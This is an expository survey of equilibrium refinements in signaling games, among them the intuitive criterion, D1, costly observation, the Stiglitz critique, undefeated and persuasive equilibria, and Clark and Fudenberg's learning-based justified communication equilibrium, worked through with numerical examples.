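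Sobel and colleagues make the same distinction. Their sender can count on the equilibrium payoff but has to guess how the receiver would respond to an unused signal. They admit they have no formal justification for treating the two differently, but suggest that players who learn from experience may come to know the usual responses sooner than the unusual ones. That is plausible for a long-established practice, but less so for players who meet once and have no record to consult.

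In the beer-quiche game, how the receiver interprets beer makes little difference to the outcome. If the receiver thinks beer was a slip that both types make equally often, nine in ten beer-drinkers are surly and there is still no duel. The same is true if both types order beer because they think quiche is dangerous and beer is safe. The receiver needs the criterion's interpretation only to be certain that the beer-drinker is surly. Interpretation matters more in the education model, where a high type has no reason to take 0.15 units of education if employers will treat it as a slip that both types make equally often.

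Battigalli and Siniscalchi want to make the assumptions of forward induction explicit so that people can judge whether those assumptions are plausible in a particular case. They don't claim to have found the right form of forward induction.

### How far rational inference goes towards D1

The intuitive criterion lets each type make its own guess about the receiver. Sobel and colleagues also consider a single sender whose guess doesn't depend on its type, perhaps because the sender formed the guess before learning its type. This makes the test stricter.

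In the settlement game, for instance, both types of defendant offer 5 and the plaintiff would refuse 3. If the two types can make different guesses about how the plaintiff would respond to 3, a negligent defendant might expect the plaintiff to accept while an innocent one does not, so the plaintiff could believe that only a negligent defendant would offer 3. The plaintiff can't believe this if both types must share the same guess, because any chance of acceptance that attracts a negligent defendant also attracts an innocent one. As under divinity, the plaintiff then can't think negligence more likely than before the offer, but doesn't have to rule it out.

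Sobel and colleagues prove that applying this reasoning to one unused signal at a time gives a test they call *co-divinity*. Every divine outcome passes it, so rational inference from a shared guess leads to a test no stricter than divinity and doesn't produce the certainty D1 requires.

The inference is even weaker when the sender has several unused signals to choose from. *The epistemic spirit of divinity* illustrates this with an employee who can stop studying after a bachelor's degree (BSc) or go on to a master's (MSc) or a doctorate (PhD). Good and bad employees are equally common. The employer wants to give a good employee the job that matches the degree, and a bad employee the junior job whatever the degree. The table shows the employee's payoffs in the relevant cases.

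| Degree and job | Good employee | Bad employee |
|---|---|---|
| BSc, junior job | 0 | 0 |
| MSc, junior job | −2 | −3 |
| MSc, middle job | 2 | 1 |
| PhD, middle job | −1 | −4 |
| PhD, senior job | 4 | 1 |

In one equilibrium everyone stops at the BSc. The employer would give someone with an MSc the junior job and someone with a PhD the middle one, so neither degree is worth the effort.

Divinity and D1 both reject this equilibrium. After an MSc, the employer's only reasonable choices are the junior and middle jobs. A good employee would gain from an MSc if the chance of the middle job were above one half, and a bad one only if it were above three quarters. Divinity therefore requires the employer to think that someone with an MSc is at least as likely to be good as bad, and D1 requires the employer to be certain that they are good. Either belief leads to the middle job, which makes an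 MSc worthwhile for both types.

But the employer could instead suppose that the employee expected the middle job after an MSc and the senior job after a PhD. A good employee would then have taken a PhD, for a payoff of 4 instead of 2, while a bad one would have got 1 from either degree. So someone who stopped at an MSc must be bad, and the employer offers the junior job. If half of the bad employees took a PhD, a third of those with PhDs would be bad, and the middle job would be an optimal response. The equilibrium therefore survives when the employer interprets both degrees as deliberate choices by a rational sender.

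The paper also questions whether a deviating sender can know what the receiver will believe, which D1 assumes by allowing only mixed best responses. A sender who deviates on purpose must expect a response other than the one the equilibrium specifies, since that one would make deviating pointless. The sender therefore can't infer from the equilibrium how the receiver will interpret the deviation.

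### When the receiver may misread the signal

If the receiver sometimes misreads signals, any observation can occur in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule always applies. Wolitzky lists Matthews and Mirman (1983) and Carlsson and Dasgupta (1997) as examples of this approach.

Suppose that the receiver mistakes one breakfast for the other 1% of the time, whatever the sender's type. If both types eat quiche, the receiver occasionally thinks they see beer. Because the error is unrelated to type, the receiver still believes the sender is surly with probability 0.9 and doesn't duel. Surly senders can therefore switch to beer safely, so pooling on quiche is not an equilibrium. If both types always drink beer, the receiver doesn't duel an apparent quiche-eater either, so some wimpish senders switch to quiche. In the resulting equilibrium, wimpish senders eat quiche about 8% of the time, and the receiver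 duels about 51% of apparent quiche-eaters. Both types almost always drink beer, and the share of wimpish senders who eat quiche falls to zero as misreading becomes rarer.

Noise doesn't always favour the outcome that the intuitive criterion selects. If all workers in the education model pool at zero and employers observe education with errors that don't depend on type, employers keep their prior belief whatever they observe. They pay everyone the average productivity, so no one gains by taking education. Pooling at zero therefore remains an equilibrium however small the errors are, although it fails the intuitive criterion. Stability allows for the possibility that high types produce most of the unexpected observations, but this kind of noise doesn't.

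### When looking costs something

In *Costly monitoring in signaling games*, Denti (2021) supposes that the receiver has to pay to observe the sender's signal. The receiver can choose how much to learn, and learning more always costs more. No one would pay to detect a signal they are sure the sender hasn't sent. In equilibrium, therefore, Bayes' rule applies to whatever the receiver observes, even if the sender deviates, and restrictions on off-path beliefs don't affect the possible outcomes.

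In the beer-quiche game, this implies that surly senders always drink beer. Suppose that they sometimes ate quiche:

1. The surly type prefers beer, so it would eat quiche only if the probability of a duel were higher after beer than after quiche, by at least one half.
2. The wimpish type prefers quiche, so it would always eat quiche.
3. To threaten beer-drinkers, the receiver must be looking for something that triggers a duel. The receiver pays to look for it only if it sometimes turns up in equilibrium.
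4. Whatever triggers the duel is more likely after beer, and only surly senders drink beer. When it turns up, the probability that the sender is wimpish is therefore at most the prior 0.1.
5. The receiver should duel only if that probability is at least one half, so the threat is irrational.

Any observation cost, however small, therefore rules out pooling on quiche. The pooling depends on the receiver's threat to duel anyone who drinks beer, which requires watching for beer. But no one who should be duelled drinks it, so watching gains the receiver nothing.

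Suppose, for example, that the receiver can pay c to see the breakfast, where c is less than 0.1. In one equilibrium, surly senders drink beer, while wimpish senders eat quiche with probability 10c and otherwise drink beer. Looking reveals a wimpish quiche-eater with probability 0.1 × 10c = c, and duelling one gains the receiver 1, so the receiver is indifferent between looking and not looking. The receiver looks half the time and duels anyone seen eating quiche, which gives the wimpish type 2 from either breakfast. As c falls to zero, the outcome approaches pooling on beer. If c is above 0.1, looking is never worthwhile, so each type has its favourite breakfast and the receiver never duels.

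Costly observation and the intuitive criterion thus select the same outcome here, but for different reasons. They differ in another of Denti's examples, where the sender's type is equally likely to be high or low, and the sender chooses left or right. The receiver responds with up or down. The sender's payoff is listed first.

| Type and signal | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| High, left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
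| High, right | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low, left | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Low, right | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

In one equilibrium, both types go left and the receiver chooses down after either signal. It fails the intuitive criterion. The low type would always lose by going right, so the receiver should conclude that a sender who goes right is the high type, and choose up. That would raise the high type's payoff from 1 to 2.

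With an observation cost, the equilibrium survives. If everyone goes left, the receiver saves the cost and chooses down without looking. A high type who goes right then gets 0, because the receiver doesn't notice. The receiver's usual response is enough to deter this deviation, whereas deterrence in the beer-quiche game requires duelling only beer-drinkers, which the receiver can't do without observing what the sender drinks.

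Pooling at zero survives in the education model for the same reason. Employers who expect nobody to have any education don't pay to check for it. They offer everyone the average wage, so education brings no reward. Small observation costs therefore don't justify selecting the Riley outcome over pooling.

Costly observation can even allow outcomes that perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes. Suppose the table were changed so that the receiver preferred up after right whatever the sender's type. A receiver who saw the sender go right would then be irrational to choose down, but a receiver who didn't look could still choose it.

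In the settlement game, by contrast, the intuitive criterion accepts the equilibrium in which both types of defendant offer 5, but Denti shows that it can't survive small observation costs. Both types offer 5 only if the plaintiff might refuse an offer of 3. The plaintiff has a reason to watch for low offers and refuse them only if some come from negligent defendants. But whenever a negligent defendant is willing to offer 3, an innocent one strictly prefers to, so all innocent defendants would offer 3 and the two types would no longer both offer 5. This argument doesn't depend on how common negligence is, so, like D1, it rejects the equilibrium even when divinity would accept it.

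These results depend on whether the receiver can choose what to look for. Denti notes that off-path beliefs matter again in a model by Bilancini and Boncinelli, where the receiver sees either the whole signal or nothing. A receiver who pays to distinguish two common signals then also sees any unexpected third one and has to interpret it.

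## The Stiglitz critique

The intuitive criterion changes what the receiver believes after an unexpected signal, but not after the expected one. Cho and Kreps reported an objection to this in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* and attributed it to Joseph Stiglitz. If the receiver expects some types to switch to the unexpected signal, it should infer that the expected signal comes only from the remaining types. Those types may then want to switch too, and once they do, switching may no longer benefit anyone.

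### How a deviation can undo itself

Suppose again that one worker in ten is a low type and nobody takes any education, so everyone earns 1.9. This equilibrium fails the intuitive criterion because a high type could identify itself by taking 0.15 units of education. Zeng continues the argument from there:

1. Employers expect high types to take 0.15 units and pay 2 for it, which gives a high type 1.925.
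2. Employers must then expect anyone without education to be a low type, so they cut the wage for no education from 1.9 to 1.
3. A low type now gets 1 by staying put and 1.85 by taking 0.15 units, so it copies the high type.
4. With both types taking 0.15 units, employers pay the average wage of 1.9 for it. A high type gets 1.825, less than it had before anyone deviated.

The criterion rules out the low type by comparing 1.85 with 1.9. But 1.9 is the right wage for uneducated workers only if nine in ten of them are high types. Zeng objects that the criterion combines the belief that high types take 0.15 units with the incompatible belief that they are still as common as before among workers with no education.

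The reversal depends on how common low types are. If they make up less than half of workers, any deviation that could tempt a high type takes less than one unit of education. Low types follow, and the high type ends up with less than it got from pooling. If low types are in the majority, a high type can go beyond the point where they would follow. With a share of 0.6, for example, each worker gets 1.4 from pooling. A high type who takes 1.1 units and earns 2 gets 1.45 after education costs. A low type who did the same would get 0.9, which is less than the 1 it gets when employers recognise it. The high type still gains from deviating after everyone has adjusted, so the critique gives no reason to keep the pooling equilibrium.

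The Stiglitz critique doesn't justify pooling on quiche either. If surly senders switch to beer, quiche identifies the wimpish type, and the receiver duels. A wimpish sender then gets 1 from quiche and 2 from beer, so it switches too. But nine in ten beer-drinkers are still surly, so the receiver doesn't duel them and the surly type still gains from switching.

In Li's loan example, by contrast, the criterion rejects the equilibrium in which both types of borrower offer an interest rate of 0.5, because a rich borrower could identify itself by offering 0.19. Once rich borrowers do this, an offer of 0.5 marks a borrower as poor and brings a much smaller loan, so poor borrowers offer 0.19 too. The investor can no longer count on repayment of a large loan and lends only about 0.084. The rich borrower ends up with about 0.068, down from 0.1.

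### The cost of separating from a rare type

Those who raise the critique often also object to the outcome that the criterion selects. When low types are in the minority, both types do better by pooling at zero than in the Riley outcome, and the gap widens as low types become rarer.

| Share of low types | Both types, pooling at zero | Low type, Riley outcome | High type, Riley outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
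| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2 (high type only) | – | 2 |

The pooling payoff rises smoothly to 2 as the share of low types falls to zero. In the Riley outcome, the high type's payoff stays at 1.5 while there is any chance of a low type, then jumps to 2 when there is none. Kreps and Sobel call this jump perhaps the least appealing feature of the result. In their used-car example, even if 99% of cars are good, the owners of good cars must offer long warranties to distinguish them from the other 1%. Kreps and Sobel find it more reasonable that the harm done by bad cars should fade as bad cars become rare, as it does under pooling.

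The reversal is the more serious objection because it concerns the reasoning behind the outcome. A wasteful outcome doesn't by itself show that the reasoning is wrong, since people can get stuck in wasteful competition for degrees.

### Why D1 has the same problem

D1 measures each type's willingness to deviate against its equilibrium payoff, so it too assumes that employers keep paying 1.9 for no education. Its inference is even easier to undermine, because a low type can gain from copying the high type before employers change their minds about workers with no education. Suppose a worker takes only 0.01 units. A high type would need a wage above 1.905 to gain and a low type a wage above 1.91, so D1 requires employers to be certain that the worker is a high type and to pay 2. At that wage a low type gets 1.99, which is more than the 1.9 it would get with no education.

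With three types, D1 can reject an equilibrium that every type prefers to the one D1 selects. In the earlier three-type example, every type gets 2.1 from pooling at zero, but D1 selects the Riley outcome, where the types get 1, 1.5 and 2. Eső and Schummer's credible deviations also lead to the Riley outcome, no matter how rare the low types are, so the objection applies to their test as well.

### Where the inference stops

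In one version of the objection, the chain of inference has no natural stopping point. In the other, anyone who relies on a speech should include it in the game as a move.

In the first version, the reasoning behind the intuitive criterion stops once employers have identified the high type, and Zeng's continuation stops once the low type has followed. Neither is an obvious stopping point. Both types taking 0.15 units is another pooling equilibrium, supported by employers' belief that anyone who takes a different amount is a low type. A high type can then stand out by taking between 0.25 and 0.35 units, and the low type will follow again.

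Suppose each new pool forms 0.15 units above the last. After six rounds, both types take 0.9 units and the high type's payoff has fallen from 1.9 to 1.45. The next step, to 1.05 units, separates them, because a low type would get at most 0.95 there and prefers to give up education and earn 1. The high type gets 1.475, then 1.5 after cutting back to one unit, which is the Riley outcome. It ends up with 0.4 less than it started with, even though each step looked profitable to it at the time.

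Rabin and Sobel (1996), in *Deviations, dynamics, and equilibrium refinements*, study chains of deviations in general. They look for *recurrent* equilibria, which are likely to persist in the long run because deviations keep leading back to them. If players make the deviations that the intuitive criterion describes, the recurrent equilibria are exactly those that pass the criterion. This partly answers the critique, because following the chain needn't change which equilibria the criterion selects. But the result depends on which deviations players can make. In the example, the high type never returns to pooling at zero because the criterion doesn't allow both types to move back together.

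### Grossman and Perry's criterion

Grossman and Perry's *perfect sequential equilibrium* does allow several types to deviate together. For an off-path signal m and a set of types K, let a(m, K) be the receiver's best response if the sender's type is in K and the types in K are as common relative to each other as they are in the prior. An equilibrium fails if, for some m and K,

- u(t, m, a(m, K)) ≥ u\*(t) for every type t in K, and the inequality is strict for at least one of them;
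- u(t, m, a(m, K)) ≤ u\*(t) for every type t outside K.

As Zeng states the test, the receiver considers a group that might have deviated, applies the prior to that group, and checks that its members gain and nobody else does.

When one worker in ten is a low type, pooling at zero fails because only the high type can gain by taking 0.15 units. The Riley outcome also fails. If a worker takes 0.05 units and employers believe that either type might have done so, they pay 1.9. This gives a low type 1.85 instead of 1 and a high type 1.875 instead of 1.5. Both types gain, so the deviation meets the conditions.

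The intuitive criterion leaves only the Riley outcome, and Grossman and Perry's test is stricter, so no other equilibrium can pass it. Pooling fails because the high type has a reason to separate. When low types are in the minority, the Riley outcome also fails, because both types would gain by pooling, so no equilibrium passes. If at least half of workers are low types, the high type no longer gains from returning to a pool, and the Riley outcome passes.

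### A speech that is not in the game

The other version of the objection starts from the implied speech. If a speech can change what an employer believes, the model should include it among the worker's options. Everyone could then anticipate it. Low types would consider making the same speech, and silence would count against a worker if employers expected high types to speak. Finding the equilibria of this larger game would show what happens, without a separate decision about how many rounds of inference to allow.

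Adding the speech can change more than which equilibrium survives. Zeng discusses a game in which the sender has two equally likely types. One signal is safe and gives the sender a payoff of 0.1. The other gives 1 if the receiver responds correctly to the sender's type, but a wrong response is so bad for the sender that it wouldn't risk an even chance of one. In one equilibrium only type 1 sends the risky signal, in another only type 2 does, and in a third neither does because the receiver would have to guess.

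If the sender could also speak, both types could send the risky signal and say which type they were, and both would get 1. No equilibrium of the original game gives both types 1, because the receiver can't tell them apart when they send the same signal. Imagining a speech when analysing a game without one can therefore be misleading, even when the sender and receiver want the same thing.

### Comparing one equilibrium with another

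Several economists have responded to the critique by requiring that a deviation be part of another equilibrium. Streb (2018), in *Credible signals*, counts a deviation as credible for a type only if that type does at least as well in the other equilibrium. The idea came from a model of a monopolist facing a possible competitor. If the competitor's prior belief already keeps it out of the market, Streb saw no reason for the monopolist to pay for a signal that separates it from weaker firms. He compares the requirement to a constitution under which parliament can bring down a government only by agreeing on its successor.

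Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite had earlier proposed *undefeated equilibrium*, in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (1993). Write u(t, E) for the payoff of type t in equilibrium E. In Zeng's simplified statement, equilibrium F defeats equilibrium E if there is a signal m that no type sends in E, such that

- at least one type sends m in F;
- every type t that sends m in F has u(t, F) ≥ u(t, E);
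- at least one of those types has u(t, F) > u(t, E).

An equilibrium is undefeated if no other equilibrium defeats it. In Kreps and Sobel's account, the receiver should, whenever possible, interpret an unexpected signal as an attempt to move to an equilibrium that the signal's senders prefer.

When one worker in ten is a low type, a worker who takes 0.15 units can no longer upset pooling at zero. In an equilibrium where both types take 0.15 units, both get less than the 1.9 they get from pooling at zero. In one where only high types take a given amount, that amount must be at least one unit, which leaves them with at most 1.5. Pooling on a small positive amount does defeat the Riley outcome. If both types take 0.05 units, for instance, low types get 1.85 and high types get 1.875, which is more than either gets in the Riley outcome. Pooling at zero can't defeat the Riley outcome directly,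 because the defeating equilibrium must use a signal that no one sends in the defeated one, and low types already take zero education in the Riley outcome.

Once more than half of workers are low types, the Riley outcome defeats pooling at zero, because the high type gets 1.5 from one unit of education and less than that from the pool. The jump in the prediction therefore moves from the point where low types disappear to the point where they make up half of workers. As their share passes one half, employers start to expect separation and the low type's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.

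With three types, undefeated equilibrium often fails to give a single answer. These are three of the equilibria in the earlier example:

| Equilibrium | Education of types 1, 2 and 3 | Payoffs of types 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Riley outcome | 0, 1, 3 | 1, 1.5, 2 |
| Pooling at zero | 0, 0, 0 | 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 |
| Upper pool | 0, 1.69, 1.69 | 1, 1.85, 2.13 |

(Zeng lists 1.1 units for the upper pool, but the low type would join the pool at that level, and the payoffs Zeng gives correspond to 1.69.)

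The upper pool defeats the Riley outcome, since both types who take 1.69 units prefer it. But the upper pool and pooling at zero are both undefeated. The middle type prefers to pool with everyone and the top type prefers the upper pool, so the types don't agree as they must for either equilibrium to defeat the other. Pooling on quiche is undefeated for a similar reason. The wimpish type also drinks beer in the alternative equilibrium and is worse off there, which under the definition is enough to stop that equilibrium from defeating pooling on quiche.

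Requiring an unused signal creates another gap. In an example from Cho and Sobel, workers can take either no education or one unit, and there are only three equilibrium outcomes. Both types prefer the one in which nobody takes education. But all three are undefeated, because at least one type takes no education in each, so pooling on no education introduces no new signal.

### Zeng's persuasiveness

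Zeng's own test, *persuasiveness*, drops both the veto and the requirement of an unused signal. It compares a challenger F with an equilibrium E by considering any signal m that some type sends in F. The types that send m in F are either willing, if they do at least as well in F as in E, or reluctant, if they do worse. F is *more persuasive* than E if at least one willing type strictly gains and the reluctant types can be ranked so that each one meets the following condition.

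Suppose a reluctant type t stays with a signal m′ that it sends in E. The receiver now assumes that all the willing types, and all the reluctant types ranked above t, have stopped sending m′. If a′ is the best response to m′ under this belief, t passes when

u(t, F) ≥ u(t, m′, a′).

If there are several best responses, the inequality must hold for the one that t likes most. The *most persuasive* equilibrium is more persuasive than every other equilibrium that gives the sender different payoffs.

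In the three-type example, the upper pool is more persuasive than pooling at zero. The top type gains 0.03 by moving to the upper pool. The middle type would at first prefer to stay, because moving would lower its payoff from 2.1 to 1.85. But once the top type has left, workers with no education produce only 1.36 on average, which is what the middle type would get by staying, so it moves too. The low type stays, and its payoff falls from 2.1 to 1. The same reasoning selects pooling on beer, since the wimpish type follows the surly type once quiche has become a sign of weakness.

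Under persuasiveness, as in the Stiglitz critique, a departure changes the meaning of the signal left behind. The test is whether the resulting moves end in another equilibrium, and the change in meaning does not by itself cancel the deviation. For games like Spence's, Zeng proves that if the sender does not randomise, a most persuasive equilibrium always exists and the sender's payoffs in it are unique. It is the equilibrium that gives the highest type its best equilibrium payoff. If several do, it is the one among them that is best for the next type down, and so on. With two types, this means pooling at zero if at most half of workers are low types, and the Riley outcome otherwise.

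| Test | Low types below one half | Low types above one half | Three-type example | Beer and quiche |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive criterion | Riley outcome | Riley outcome | Several outcomes | Beer |
| D1 | Riley outcome | Riley outcome | Riley outcome | Beer |
| Grossman and Perry | None | Riley outcome | None | Beer |
| Undefeated equilibrium | Pooling at zero | Riley outcome | Pooling at zero, upper pool | Both |
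| Persuasiveness | Pooling at zero | Riley outcome | Upper pool | Beer |

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s in models where the uninformed side moves first. Suppose employers offer contracts that specify both education and a wage, and everyone accepts a wage of 1.9 with no education. A rival employer could offer 1.98 for 0.15 units of education. After the cost of education, a high type would get 1.905 and accept, while a low type would get 1.83 and refuse. The rival would make a profit of 0.02 per worker.

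Charles Wilson proposed in 1977 that a new contract should upset an equilibrium only if it remains profitable after employers withdraw the contracts it makes unprofitable. In this example, the original contract now attracts only low types and loses 0.9 on each, so employers withdraw it. The low types then accept the rival's contract, which loses an average of 0.08 per worker. The rival's contract therefore fails Wilson's test, for the same reason that the high type's deviation fails in the Stiglitz critique. Zeng shows that if each contract has to break even on its own, persuasiveness selects the same outcome when workers move first as Wilson's concept does when employers move first.

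### When the comparisons run in circles

Outside games like Spence's, comparing whole equilibria can fail to single one out. In the game with a safe signal and a risky one, the equilibrium in which only type 1 sends the risky signal is more persuasive than the one in which only type 2 does, and vice versa. The receiver therefore has two equally good interpretations of the risky signal.

A game from Mailath and his co-authors produces a longer cycle. There are three equally likely types and four essentially different equilibria.

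| Equilibrium | Types that send its distinctive signal | Payoffs of types 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 3 | 5, 2, 4 |
| B | 1 and 2 | 4, 5, 2 |
| C | 2 and 3 | 2, 4, 5 |
| Pooling | None | 2, 2, 2 |

Types 1 and 3 both prefer A to B, types 1 and 2 both prefer B to C, and types 2 and 3 both prefer C to A. No equilibrium is most persuasive or undefeated.

Zeng suggests that the pooling equilibrium is the most reasonable prediction, although each of the other three is more persuasive. Type 1 would get 5 in A, but only if the receiver believes type 3 sends the same signal. Since type 3 would do better in C, the receiver may suspect that only type 1 sent the signal and choose a response that gives type 1 a payoff of −2. Pooling avoids this risk. The argument is sensible for this game, but it selects the least persuasive equilibrium in a case where the ranking fails, and Zeng leaves open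 whether it applies more widely.

Streb's approach can also lead to cycles, including in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. When it does, his basic rule places no restriction on beliefs. He adds a stricter version that recalculates the payoffs from a deviation based on which types would want to make it, and repeats this until the process settles or clearly won't.

### The equilibrium as a status quo

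Defenders of the intuitive criterion can reject the second step of the critique, in which employers cut the wage for workers with no education. They treat the equilibrium as a settled status quo and apply the test to a single departure from it. If the equilibrium payoff is guaranteed, as in the model of Sobel and colleagues, a low type who doesn't deviate gets 1.9 whatever the high types do, and so has no reason to follow them.

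This is a good description of a large labour market with a long history. If one high type among thousands takes 0.15 units of education, the other workers without education are as productive as before, and employers have no reason to pay them less. The two beliefs that Zeng finds incompatible can then both be accurate. The status quo can even continue after a fair number of departures. If employers pay 2 for 0.15 units, low types start to follow only when the wage for no education has dropped below 1.85, which happens once about 37% of the high types have left.

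But every high type has the same reason to leave. The reply shows that pooling at zero is vulnerable to a deviation that employers interpret correctly. It doesn't show that the market will settle on the Riley outcome, because the status quo disappears once enough high types have acted on the argument. Zeng cites a dynamic model by Nöldeke and Samuelson (1997) in which the long-run outcomes of the two-type education game always include the one that persuasiveness selects, but may not include the Riley outcome. Clark and Fudenberg found that a learning model can also favour the criterion, so anyone who appeals to experience has to specify how people learn.

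The reply is weaker when players meet once and have no history. An employer must then decide what to pay workers without education by predicting which types will go without it. If the employer accepts the criterion's argument and expects high types to accept it too, he can't predict that everyone will pool. The argument therefore works as a proof by contradiction against pooling among players who expect each other to reason this way, but they can't use it to work out what to expect instead.

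*Rationalization in Signaling Games* (Battigalli, 2006) examines what forward induction implies when players don't start from an agreed equilibrium. In a job-market model, forward induction leads to the separating outcome with the least education only if the high and low types are different enough. If they are more alike, it only gives bounds on how much education each type might choose.

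## When the speech is a real message

One version of the Stiglitz critique is that anyone who relies on a speech should include it in the game. Clark and Fudenberg do this with a model in which a sender can attach a free message to any signal, and both sides learn from experience how the other behaves. An equilibrium has to last in a population where some senders actually make the speech. Every equilibrium that can last passes the intuitive criterion, but some of them fail D1, and some equilibria that pass D1 can't last.

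### A population that learns

The model has a large population of senders, with a fixed share of each type, and a large population of receivers. In every period, each sender meets a randomly chosen receiver and picks a signal and a message. The receiver sees both and responds. Afterwards, the receiver learns the sender's type and the sender sees what the receiver did. The two will almost certainly never meet again, so neither gains by building a reputation. Some people then leave, and newcomers take their place.

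Newcomers don't know how the other side behaves, and they learn only from their own matches. Their initial beliefs give some probability to every possible run of experience, so Bayes' rule always applies. Clark and Fudenberg study *steady states*, in which individuals go on learning but the share of people with each history stays the same.

Receivers learn the sender's type whatever they do, so they have no reason to experiment and choose the best response for the current match. That assumption is realistic for an employer who discovers how productive each worker is, but less so in the settlement game, where a plaintiff who accepts an offer may never find out whether the defendant was negligent.

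Senders do have a reason to experiment, because they see only the response to the signal and message they chose. Suppose everyone eats quiche, and a young surly sender thinks there is a 5% chance that receivers never duel beer-drinkers and a 95% chance that they always do. A sender who tries beer will probably lose 1. But if there is no duel, the sender gains 1 now and in every later period. The trial is worthwhile if the sender values each period at more than about 95% of the one before. A less patient sender never tries beer, and so never finds out if their belief about it is wrong. The same can happen to impatient senders in the earlier learning model of *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, which has no messages.

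Experimenting eventually stops being worthwhile. A sender who has tried a signal many times knows how receivers usually respond to it, and another trial is unlikely to change what the sender does next.

### Why senders must play more often than receivers

Inexperienced senders may try out false claims that they later abandon because lying doesn't benefit them. If receivers hear enough false claims, they stop trusting such claims, even if no experienced sender would lie. Clark and Fudenberg therefore assume that a typical sender plays many more matches than a typical receiver, so most of the senders that a receiver meets are experienced.

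Suppose, for example, that every sender tries a certain false claim 20 times before giving it up. If senders play 10,000 matches, a receiver hears the claim in one match out of 500, and about nine in ten receivers who play 50 matches never hear it. If senders play only 50 matches, receivers hear it in two matches out of five, and most hear it within their first two matches.

Clark and Fudenberg's results describe what happens as three quantities increase, in this order:

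1. Senders' lifetimes become long. A sender with a given degree of patience experiments only a limited number of times, so experiments take up a shrinking share of a longer life.
2. Senders become patient. They then experiment enough to discover anything that would be better than what they are doing.
3. Receivers' lifetimes become long. Their experience of common signals then outweighs their initial beliefs.

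An outcome is *learning-stable* if steady states approach it in this limit, and at least one such outcome always exists. (Clark and Fudenberg call these outcomes "stable", but the idea is unrelated to strategic stability.)

The first two steps have to come in this order because very patient senders might spend most of a limited life experimenting, and Clark and Fudenberg don't know how to show that such senders would stop. The order of the last two steps matters less. In their *Online Appendix for “Justified Communication Equilibrium”*, they let patience and receivers' lifetimes increase together and get the same result, provided the outcome meets a further condition, which holds, for instance, if receivers strictly prefer their usual responses to the usual signals.

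The results don't require senders to live longer than receivers. They also hold if both live equally long but receivers play only now and then. If both sides play equally often, Clark and Fudenberg haven't been able to derive any interesting restrictions. If receivers play much more often than senders, every learning-stable outcome is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but Clark and Fudenberg don't know whether it has to satisfy anything more.

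The model therefore fits a large firm that signals to many workers, each of whom deals with only a few firms. It fits Spence's labour market less well, because a worker chooses an education once or twice in a lifetime, while an employer may see thousands of applicants.

### A message for every claim, and initial trust

The main theorem needs two assumptions about messages. The first is that there are enough messages for the sender to say "I am sending m, and my type is in J" for every signal m and every nonempty set of types J. With three types, that makes seven claims for each signal. The message can also include an argument like the one Cho and Kreps imagined, but the receiver doesn't have to follow it.

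The second assumption, *initial trust*, is that receivers act on a claim until they have seen it prove false. More exactly, if a receiver has never met a sender with a type outside J who sent m with the claim "my type is in J", the receiver responds to that combination with an action in BR(J, m), that is, a best response to m under some belief that puts all its weight on J.

When a beer-drinker says "I'm surly", the receiver needs to think only that the claim is more likely true than not, because duelling is then a mistake. The assumption also doesn't restrict what the receiver does after meeting a single liar.

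Initial trust requires much less reasoning from the receiver than the implied speech does. To follow the speech, a receiver has to know what each type wants and what it gets in equilibrium. The tests that Farrell and Rabin proposed for cheap talk also require the receiver to check the sender's incentives. In Clark and Fudenberg's model, the receiver doesn't need to know the sender's payoffs, and false claims die out because senders don't gain by making them.

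Clark and Fudenberg call initial trust "mild and plausible". It is easy to accept for a receiver who knows little about senders, but one who can see that a bad firm would want to pass for a good one might be suspicious from the start. The appendix therefore considers more careful receivers, who trust a new claim only if they think that the types it describes are the only ones that could gain from being believed. Learning then leads to a similar but weaker test. The theorem fails if there is no initial trust or if there are no messages.

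### Justified types and the equilibrium they define

Let ΔBR(T, m) be the set of all mixtures of actions in which each action is a best response to m for some belief, though not necessarily the same belief. This set contains every mixed best response and may contain other mixtures as well. As before, u\*(t) is type t's equilibrium payoff. Type t is *justified* for signal m if there is a response α in ΔBR(T, m) for which

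u(t, m, α) ≥ u\*(t), and u(t′, m, α) ≤ u\*(t′) for every other type t′.

Type t counts as justified in sending m if some response would make t willing to send it without making any other type eager to. If no type meets this condition, all types count as justified. In equilibrium, that happens only when m is equilibrium dominated for every type.

Universal divinity excludes types in the same way but considers only mixed best responses. Clark and Fudenberg show that, when applied to the wider set of responses, its condition excludes the same types as the condition in the never-a-weak-best-response test (NWBR).

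The wider set can also be used to define a weaker kind of equilibrium. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium with heterogeneous off-path beliefs* is like an ordinary perfect Bayesian equilibrium, except that the response to an off-path combination of signal and message can be any mixture in ΔBR(T, m). Each receiver still responds optimally to a belief, but their beliefs may differ, and the sender faces the average of their responses.

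J(m) is the set of types that are justified for m. A *justified communication equilibrium* is an equilibrium of this weaker kind in which, for every signal m, at least one message leads receivers to respond with a mixture in ΔBR(J(m), m). After that message, receivers use only actions that are optimal for some belief about the justified types.

One message is enough because the sender can choose which message to send. When both types eat quiche, for example, the surly type is the only justified type for beer, since the wimpish type would do worse by drinking it, however the receiver responded. Some message sent with beer, such as "I'm surly", must therefore prevent a duel. The surly type would order beer and send that message, so pooling on quiche is not a justified communication equilibrium. This is true even if receivers would duel anyone who drank beer in silence.

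### Why distrust of a justified claim can't last

Clark and Fudenberg prove in Theorem 1 that every learning-stable outcome is a justified communication equilibrium. They first show that every such outcome is an equilibrium with heterogeneous off-path beliefs. Experienced senders have found their best option, and experienced receivers know what the usual signals mean. Receivers may disagree about what a rare signal means, but each responds to it optimally given some belief.

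To show that the further condition holds, take any signal m and let J be the set of types justified for it. Consider the claim "my type is in J", and let α be the average response to m when it is accompanied by that claim.

1. No type gains by sending m with the claim. If a type did gain, experienced senders of that type would have discovered this and would be doing it already.
2. Every unjustified type strictly loses by doing so. If such a type at least broke even, the definition implies that some other type would strictly gain, which contradicts step 1.
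3. Unjustified senders therefore give up the claim once they have enough experience. Only beginners go on making it falsely, and beginners are a tiny fraction of senders, so hardly any receiver ever hears the claim from an unjustified type.
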